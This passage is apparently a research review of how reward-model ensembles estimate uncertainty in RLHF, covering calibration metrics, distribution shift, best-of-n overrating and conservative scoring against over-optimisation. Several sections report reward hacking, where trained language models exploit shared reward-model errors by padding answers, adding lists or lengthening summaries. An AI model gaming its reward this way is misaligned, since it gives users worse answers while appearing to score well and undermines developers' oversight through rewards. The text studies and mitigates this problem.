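Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active learning failed. Their conclusion is uncertain because they didn't calculate the correlation that a perfect estimate would have reached. If typical errors varied little between summaries, the correlation of 0.36 could be close to the maximum. Random selection would then be hard to beat because most comparisons were about equally worth labelling. They acknowledge that random selection may be unusually strong on a task as narrow as summarisation, and propose estimating the best result any selection method could achieve.

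The oracle may also have made the test too easy. It was a reward model, so the ensemble could probably imitate it more closely than it could imitate people. Any mistake about human preferences that the oracle and the ensemble shared would have counted as correct.

### Why ensemble members may be too alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members disagree too little because they all start from the same pre-trained language model. If that model's internal features represent length clearly and factual accuracy poorly, every member may learn that raters like long summaries, even if each saw different labels. On a long but inaccurate summary, three members might predict 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 when the true share is 0.50. Their variance would be tiny despite the large error, because disagreement reveals only the errors that members don't share.

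This puts two ways of saving labels in conflict. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pre-trained model has already learned, but this also keeps the ensemble members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into the pre-trained model itself. They tested neither, so their explanation remained a conjecture.

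They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, because the correlation rose with ensemble size, but their own figures make this doubtful. If predictions follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from three members is typically off by about 100% of its true value, and one calculated from 42 members by 22%. Using 42 members therefore removes most of the random error in the variance, yet the correlation was still only 0.36. Adding more members of the same kind would probably help little.

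Reward heads that share a pre-trained model can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a single two-billion-parameter Gemma model, each with only 2,048 trainable parameters. Trained on the same data, the heads still disagreed on prompts from all four parts of RewardBench. The paper takes this as evidence of real differences in what the heads learned, but the disagreement doesn't show that they disagree most where they are wrong. Better evidence comes from Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 ensemble, which also shared one language model. It made much better joint predictions than a single network, though only for simulated raters.

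### Upper and lower bounds in *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty that earlier studies had mostly used one at a time:

- The head ensemble trains 20 small networks on the features of a frozen language model.
- The adapter ensemble trains eight sets of small additions to the language model's layers.
- The dropout method trains one language model with DPO, then switches off random parts of its final features in 20 different ways.
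- The Bayesian linear head fits one weight per feature and uses a covariance matrix to calculate how uncertain the weights are.

Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define a range from r − βu to r + βu. The upper bound on the probability of preferring A to B uses the top of A's range and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound uses the bottom of A's and the top of B's. If A's range runs from 1.7 to 2.3 and B's from 0.7 to 1.3, the reward difference lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and the probability between 0.60 and 0.83. In this framework, a prediction is confident if the two ranges don't overlap, as in this example.

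The expected bound calibration error checks whether observed frequencies go outside the bounds. It sorts comparisons into bins by their upper bound and computes

EBCE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × max(observed frequencyₘ − average upper boundₘ, 0)

If the average upper bound in a bin is 0.83 and the first response wins 80% of the time, the bin adds nothing to the EBCE. If the first response wins 90% of the time, the gap is 0.07. Every pair appears in both orders, so the lower bounds have the same error. A model whose bounds were always 0 and 1 would have an EBCE of zero, so a low EBCE shows that the bounds are wide enough but not that they are useful.

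A ranking score therefore rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each are confident. The table applies the formula to four invented models with 100 comparisons each.

| Model | Correct (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
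| Usually confident only when right | 80 (60) | 20 (5) | 0.58 |
| Confidence unrelated to being right | 80 (52) | 20 (13) | 0.26 |
| Always confident | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 0.40 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 90 (90) | 10 (10) | 0.62 |

The most accurate model scores highest even though it doesn't estimate uncertainty. A high score is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty tracks error, especially when models differ in accuracy.

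### What mattered most in the comparison

*RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. It repeated the training on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. Some models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models of up to eight billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

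The starting model and its size had the largest effect on the scores. The head ensemble and the Bayesian linear head, which can't change the language model's features, did much better when started from Skywork. With the general Qwen models, they fell behind the adapter ensemble and the dropout method, which can adapt the language model. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

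The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The ranking also depends on the width of the bounds, which the researchers set by hand, using a β of 2 for the head ensemble and the dropout method and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head.

Calibration varied less, with the ECE below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04 in most settings. The clearest exception was the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the EBCE rose sharply.

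These results give a developer good reason to start from an existing reward model, but they are weaker evidence that doing so improves the uncertainty estimate. The Skywork models had both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions, and *RewardUQ* argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain their advantage. But a more accurate model has more correct predictions to be confident about. *RewardUQ* doesn't report a rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and true error, and one couldn't be computed from RewardBench's labels because they record only which response is better.

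All four methods also build on a single pre-trained model, so the comparison doesn't test Gleave and Irving's conjecture. Starting from a reward model may hide shared mistakes. If training on the 26 million earlier pairs biased Skywork's features towards confident-sounding answers, all 20 heads on those features could inherit the error.

### A new test in October 2026

Some recent methods assume that uncertainty tracks error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of uncertainty bounds the size of the errors in a reward. This is much stronger than assuming a correlation, because it rules out large errors wherever uncertainty is low. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead treats the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate as a precondition for using it.

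In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested the link between estimated uncertainty and error with five preference models fine-tuned from one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each learned from about 10,000 comparisons, and no two models shared any prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, supplied all the labels. On 37,614 new comparisons, the five models' average prediction disagreed with the label 24.3% of the time.

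Errors were more common where the five models' predictions differed more. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. Formenti and colleagues also compared three scores for finding errors, using AUROC to measure how well each score separates errors from correct predictions. Random guessing would again give 0.5.

| Score | AUROC | Error rate in the top 10% |
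|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the average prediction to 0.5 | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance between members | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Information gain | 0.654 | 39.7% |

Both measures of disagreement did worse than closeness to 0.5, which ignores how much the members disagree. But the test counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from a single label, so this result doesn't show that closeness to 0.5 is the better measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model correctly gives half the comparisons a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.9. It would match the labels 75% of the time, and closeness to 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.70, close to the measured values, even though the model has no epistemic uncertainty.

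The same objection partly applies to the variance. When members' reward differences range from −0.5 to 0.5, their probabilities range from 0.38 to 0.62, but differences from 2.5 to 3.5 give probabilities from only 0.92 to 0.97. The same disagreement about reward therefore produces more variance near a probability of 0.5, where labels are also hardest to predict. A fairer test would check whether variance still predicts errors among comparisons with the same average prediction.

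Ranking by closeness to 0.5 makes more sense when the labels contain little noise. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses this ranking with models that judge whether each step of a solution is correct, and reports that the ranking and ensemble disagreement complement each other. Taste affects judgments of a step's correctness less than it affects judgments of a summary's quality, so a prediction near 0.5 is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge.

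Formenti and colleagues' models also made similar predictions, despite being trained on separate data. In half the comparisons, the standard deviation of their predictions was below 0.054. Individual models agreed with the labels on 74.1% to 75.2% of comparisons, and averaging all five raised this only to 75.7%. That fits Gleave and Irving's conjecture, although noise in the labels would also limit the gain from averaging.

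Researchers now have better starting models than in 2022 and can estimate uncertainty with less compute, and *RewardUQ* has made it easier to compare methods. But the members of these ensembles all start from the same pre-trained model, and the evidence that their disagreement predicts error is still moderate and comes mainly from simulated or automated raters.

### Scaling disagreement separately from noise

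An ensemble might rank comparisons correctly but disagree too little everywhere. Ordinary temperature scaling can't correct this, because it changes confidence without regard to disagreement. *JUCAL* uses two constants instead. For a comparison in which member m predicts a reward difference dₘ and the members' average is d̄, its formula becomes

new dₘ = (d̄ + c₂(dₘ − d̄)) / c₁

The constant c₁ works like a temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict differences of 1.9 and 2.1 for one pair, and 1 and 3 for another. The average probabilities are 0.88 and 0.84. With c₁ at 1 and c₂ at 3, they become 0.88 and 0.63, so confidence falls noticeably only for the pair on which the members disagree more.

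*JUCAL* chooses both constants by minimising the log loss on held-out labels. In text classification, this lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods, and an ensemble of five models could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. Those experiments didn't involve human preferences.

The method couldn't correct an error that all members share, because there would be no disagreement to scale. It also multiplies every disagreement about reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change which comparisons have the most disagreement. But fitting c₂ to human preferences would still be a useful test, and it needs only ordinary labels. If the best value were close to zero, the ensemble's disagreement would add nothing to its predictions of new choices.

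### What repeated labels would show

A single human label says very little about the true share of raters who prefer a response. As *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out, preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 can end up as the same label. Suppose the true share is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.6. The average squared gap between a label (1 or 0) and the prediction is

0.7 × 0.3 + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.21 + 0.01

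Only the 0.01 comes from the model's error, and the rest is disagreement between raters. Asking more raters about the same comparison reduces the noise but leaves the model's error unchanged.

| Raters per comparison | Typical sampling error in the share | Part of the squared gap due to the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 83% |

Measuring the error on each comparison therefore takes around 100 raters, which is rarely affordable, so Gleave and Irving needed an oracle.

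Two raters per comparison are enough to measure the average squared error over a group of comparisons. Subtracting the prediction from each label and multiplying the two differences gives an estimate for each comparison. In the example, the product is 0.16 if both raters choose the first response, −0.24 if they split and 0.36 if both choose the second. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the average is 0.01, which equals the model's squared error. Because the raters judge independently, their random deviations cancel out on average.

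A researcher could sort comparisons into ten groups by ensemble disagreement and check whether this average rises from group to group. With about 2,000 comparisons in each group, the standard error would be about 0.005, which is low enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The version of HelpSteer3 that Fang and colleagues used would be suitable. It has about 20,000 comparisons with several human ratings each, though some would have to be set aside for training.

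More raters per comparison also help separate serious errors from near-ties. Formenti and colleagues trained language models to write pairs of responses that the members of their ensemble would disagree about, then asked the AI judge about each of 1,600 pairs 11 times. The majority of the judge's verdicts contradicted the ensemble in 19.4% of all pairs and in 29.7% of those with high ensemble disagreement. In about three quarters of the contradicted high-disagreement pairs, more than 80% of the verdicts went against the ensemble, so most were clear mistakes by the ensemble. Repeated verdicts from one AI judge don't show how much people would disagree, but the same procedure would work with human raters.

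Repeated labels are probably more useful for testing than for training, since Li and colleagues' best judge was trained on one vote per comparison. A developer could pay for a second rater only on the held-out comparisons.

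## What happens to calibration on new data and under optimisation

Calibration depends on which answers are compared as well as on the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives every answer in a group a 0.70 probability of beating a standard answer. Half the answers are short, and raters prefer them to the standard one 90% of the time. The other half are long, and raters prefer them 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so the reward model is calibrated on this group. If the language model later writes nine long answers for every short one, raters will prefer its answers only 54% of the time, and the 0.70 prediction will be 16 percentage points too high.

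The mix can change because users start asking for different things, or because a developer selects or trains for high rewards, which favours whatever the reward model overrates.

### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an early open reward model on human comparisons of English summaries. They then tested it with the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The table averages the results over the three languages. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

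| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost 7 percentage points but confidence by only about 1. Translating the prompts lowered confidence more than accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translations themselves, since people had judged only the English originals.

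LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Heavier changes lowered confidence too, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. This improvement is not reassuring, because a model that gives two nonsensical responses equal chances is calibrated but useless. A language model in training usually writes fluent text, so its responses are more likely to resemble the slightly altered ones, where overconfidence was worst.

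LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar comparisons with a score that is high when both responses have low rewards. It had an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated prompts. The score would be poor at detecting when training exploits the reward model, because responses with wrongly high rewards would look familiar.

Newer reward models can stay reasonably calibrated when the dataset changes. Most of those in *RewardUQ* did on RewardBench, although the smaller ones were slightly overconfident in their confident predictions. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on users' conversations, reports an ECE of 2.8% on another benchmark, compared with 8.8% for an older model. But *WildReward* first fitted the scale of the probabilities to half of that benchmark, so the figure shows how well calibration can be restored with labels from the new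 data.

Changing which language model writes the responses can alone cause overconfidence. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. They overestimated this chance, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems came from the difficult AIME mathematics competition. Recalibration largely removed the bias, but simpler correction methods did poorly on the AIME problems.

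A preference model that is well calibrated on familiar data can also misjudge an unfamiliar response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three comparisons that an Anthropic preference model got confidently wrong. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was well written but misleading. Anthropic's researchers had written one of the misleading answers, an explanation of US presidential elections with several subtle errors, whereas the preference model had learned only from responses by language models.

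### Why the highest-scoring response tends to be overrated

Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest reward is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.77. The table shows how this average grows with the number of responses. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry prediction of how likely the highest-reward response is to be preferred to an equally good response whose reward has no error, when the true probability is 0.50.

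| Candidates | Average error of the winner | Predicted chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.96 |

In principle, calibration can correct for this. Suppose the responses' true quality also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any difference in reward is then error, so a calibrated model would halve its rewards. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an uncorrected reward 2.50 above average and a true quality 1.25 above average, which matches the halved reward.

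This correction is right for the winning response only if errors are as common among the top responses as among typical ones. An ordinary test set gives little evidence about this because it contains few top responses. Only about one response in 26 scores as high as the best of 16 does on average, and a set of a few thousand may contain none that score as high as the best of 10,000. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less calibrated at high scores, which they attribute to a lack of data there. Their final preference model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from the original model, 70% between responses that an earlier preference model had helped select, and 67% between responses from models trained with reinforcement learning.

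### From selection to over-optimisation

Policy training, which trains a language model to score highly on the reward model, makes this problem worse. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, including overrated ones, so the next batch contains more overrated responses. Further updates can lead to responses that the original model would almost never have written.

The KL divergence from the original model gives a rough comparison. For picking the best of n responses, it is at most

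log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 candidates gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the original model. Reaching 20 nats this way would take more than a billion candidates, but reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences because it changes the model itself.

Training a language model to maximise a learned reward often leads to reward over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Bai and colleagues looked for this by training two preference models on separate halves of their data and using only one to train the language model. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The gap between its scores and true quality may have been larger than the gap between the two models, since this test can't detect mistakes that both models made.

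Bai and colleagues also describe earlier models that told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data gave little guidance on how to answer sensitive questions in a sophisticated way. Training pushed the models' harmlessness scores into a range with few labels.

*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for programming agents, argues that miscalibration distorts policy training directly, because the gap between reward and true success rate at each reward level multiplies the update. But this gap is an average over all answers with the same reward. In the example with long and short answers, the gap at a reward of 0.70 is zero, yet training reinforces both kinds equally, even though raters like the short answers much more. A low ECE at the start therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation.

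### Conservative scoring with ensembles

A developer can lower the rewards of overrated responses if ensemble members disagree about them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the members' rewards: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies each method to three invented responses, with a multiple of 0.5.

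| | Members' rewards | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Overrated by one member | 1.0, 1.0, 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Overrated by all members | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Unlike the mean, both conservative rules correctly rank the plain answer above the one that a single member overrates. All three rules fail on the last response because the members agree on the wrong reward.

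Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters as a simulated rater, and swapped 25% of its labels in some experiments. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. When the ensembles were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 75% over the average single model.

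Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in policy training, where the conservative rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the improvement. With noisy labels, disagreement between the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the ensemble detected some of the exploited errors.

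### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensemble members are too alike because they start from the same pre-trained model, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pre-training with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

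All the reward models did about equally well on familiar data. On summaries, for example, the accuracy of the largest ones had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. They disagreed much more when used to select the best response. Two models with different pre-training usually chose different responses from the same set of 16. When one model chose a response, others with the same pre-training also tended to overrate it, while those with different pre-training gave it a significantly lower reward.

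Ensembles whose members differed in pre-training also gave better results. For the largest models on summaries, responses selected by these ensembles' average reward beat the original model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test whether the more varied ensembles were better at choosing which comparisons to label.

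Ensembles of preference models still made important errors even when their members were pre-trained differently. When language models were trained against these ensembles, the share of helpful answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The members of each ensemble rewarded the same changes, so combining them didn't help.

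Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but not enough about responses far from the training data. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the reward for every extra 100 words, because slightly longer summaries were better in the data. For 100 extra words, they predict that raters will prefer the longer summary 71%, 73% and 75% of the time. For 1,000 extra words, all three predictions are above 99.9%, even if raters would strongly dislike such a long summary. The variance penalty would hardly help, because it would lower the average reward only from 10 to 9.67.

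The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues say conservative scoring practically eliminates over-optimisation when picking the best response, but they too needed a KL penalty during policy training. Their label noise was random, so it wouldn't have led every reward model in the ensemble to give lists higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, which can contain such patterns. They found more over-optimisation when they judged the results with a language model that hadn't been trained on the same preferences, so judging with a model trained on the same data as the reward models can hide the problem.

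### Recent work on penalising uncertainty

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by every member of an ensemble can't be detected from their scores alone. If every member scores a response 4, its true quality could be 4, or it could be 1, with every member overrating it by 3. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence other than the scores.

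Their analysis also shows how little extra members can add. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this number of independent members:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one test, an ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8. The true correlation may be lower, because the test measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

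Afrin and Shihab also compared scoring rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and an ensemble of five reward models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score, or a rule with an uncertainty penalty, gave 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The ensemble overrated its chosen solutions less than single members did. These two conservative rules mattered more in Coste and colleagues' experiments, possibly because choosing from 12,500 candidates is a much stronger test than choosing from 32.

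*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports a stronger result for a method that discounts rewards when ensemble members or annotators disagree. With 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations, safety violations stayed near zero under this method but rose steadily under the comparison methods. However, random noise is a favourable test for this method because it doesn't push every ensemble member towards the same mistake.

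*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives these penalties a common justification. It replaces each reward with a probability distribution and derives an adjusted reward for policy training. One of its approaches assumes an unfavourable distribution close to the estimated one. If the estimated distribution is a bell curve, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of its variance, as Coste and colleagues' rule does. This still doesn't penalise errors that the reward models share.

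Another approach penalises unfamiliar responses instead of disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts an amount proportional to

√(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where h describes how a response's internal features differ from a reference point, and Σ is the covariance of those features in responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with distance even if every reward model would agree, so it could catch a summary of extreme length. But it also penalises responses that are unusual because they are unusually good. It might not stop a drift towards lists either, since a single list looks ordinary when 8% of the original responses contain one.

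### Repairing errors with fresh labels

Asking people to compare the current model's responses provides the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. Suppose training has led a language model to pad its answers, and the reward model gives a padded answer a 0.95 probability of beating a plain one. Suppose also that raters are evenly split between the two. A label preferring the padded answer pushes its reward advantage up by 0.05, and a label preferring the plain answer pushes it down by 0.95. The average push is therefore 0.45 towards the plain answer, and it shrinks to zero as the predicted probability approaches 0.50.

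This repair needs only a point estimate of reward, not an estimate of uncertainty. As the language model produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates, more of them appear in the comparisons, so the new labels cover the responses on which the reward model's errors matter most. This advantage of online learning probably accounts for part of the gain that Asghari and colleagues measured over offline training.

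Choosing comparisons by disagreement could even delay the correction of an error that every member shares. Among the three invented responses, every member gives the universally overrated one the same 0.88 probability of beating the plain answer, so infomax would not choose that pair. It would compare the plain answer with the one that a single member overrates. Passive sampling would include the universally overrated response in two thirds of its pairs. In Asghari and colleagues' simulation, infomax still did better than plain online training, so any such delay evidently did not outweigh its benefits there.

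Bai and colleagues tested fresh labels from human raters by deploying their latest language models to crowdworkers for about five weeks. They added the new comparisons to their data and retrained the preference and language models roughly once a week. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once. In a controlled experiment, they trained one language model using about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another using the same number split evenly between the original responses, responses selected by a preference model, and responses from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Since the datasets were the same size, the gain came from which responses people had judged. Bai and colleagues did not use an ensemble to choose those responses.

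Reweighting old labels can sometimes replace collecting new ones. If lists make up 8% of the labelled responses but 50% of the current ones, a developer could give each labelled list 11.5 times the weight of any other response, so that lists carry half the total weight. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this works only if the old data cover the new cases and people would judge them in the same way. It can't help with summaries longer than any that people have judged, or with lists in kinds of answers where nobody used them before.

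The number of new labels needed depends on what has gone wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a study of when language models should abstain from answering mathematics questions, found that 25 labelled questions from a new dataset were enough to bring error rates back under control, although the models then answered fewer questions. That method only had to reset a threshold, whereas correcting a reward model that has learned to score padded responses too highly means changing how it ranks responses, which probably takes more labels.

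It is also less clear how much ensembles help when new labels are collected during policy training. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels beforehand and left open whether conservative scoring would help as much if the reward model were regularly updated. An ensemble could still be useful between updates, when the language model may exploit errors raters haven't yet seen.

More labels from the same raters can't correct an error they share. If most crowdworkers preferred the misleading answer about US elections because they didn't check its facts, a preference model that favoured it would be predicting their choices correctly. Further labels from them would make the model more confident in that prediction, and online training would produce more answers like it. Correcting the error would take raters who check the facts, or another source of evidence, such as a program that verifies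 the answer.
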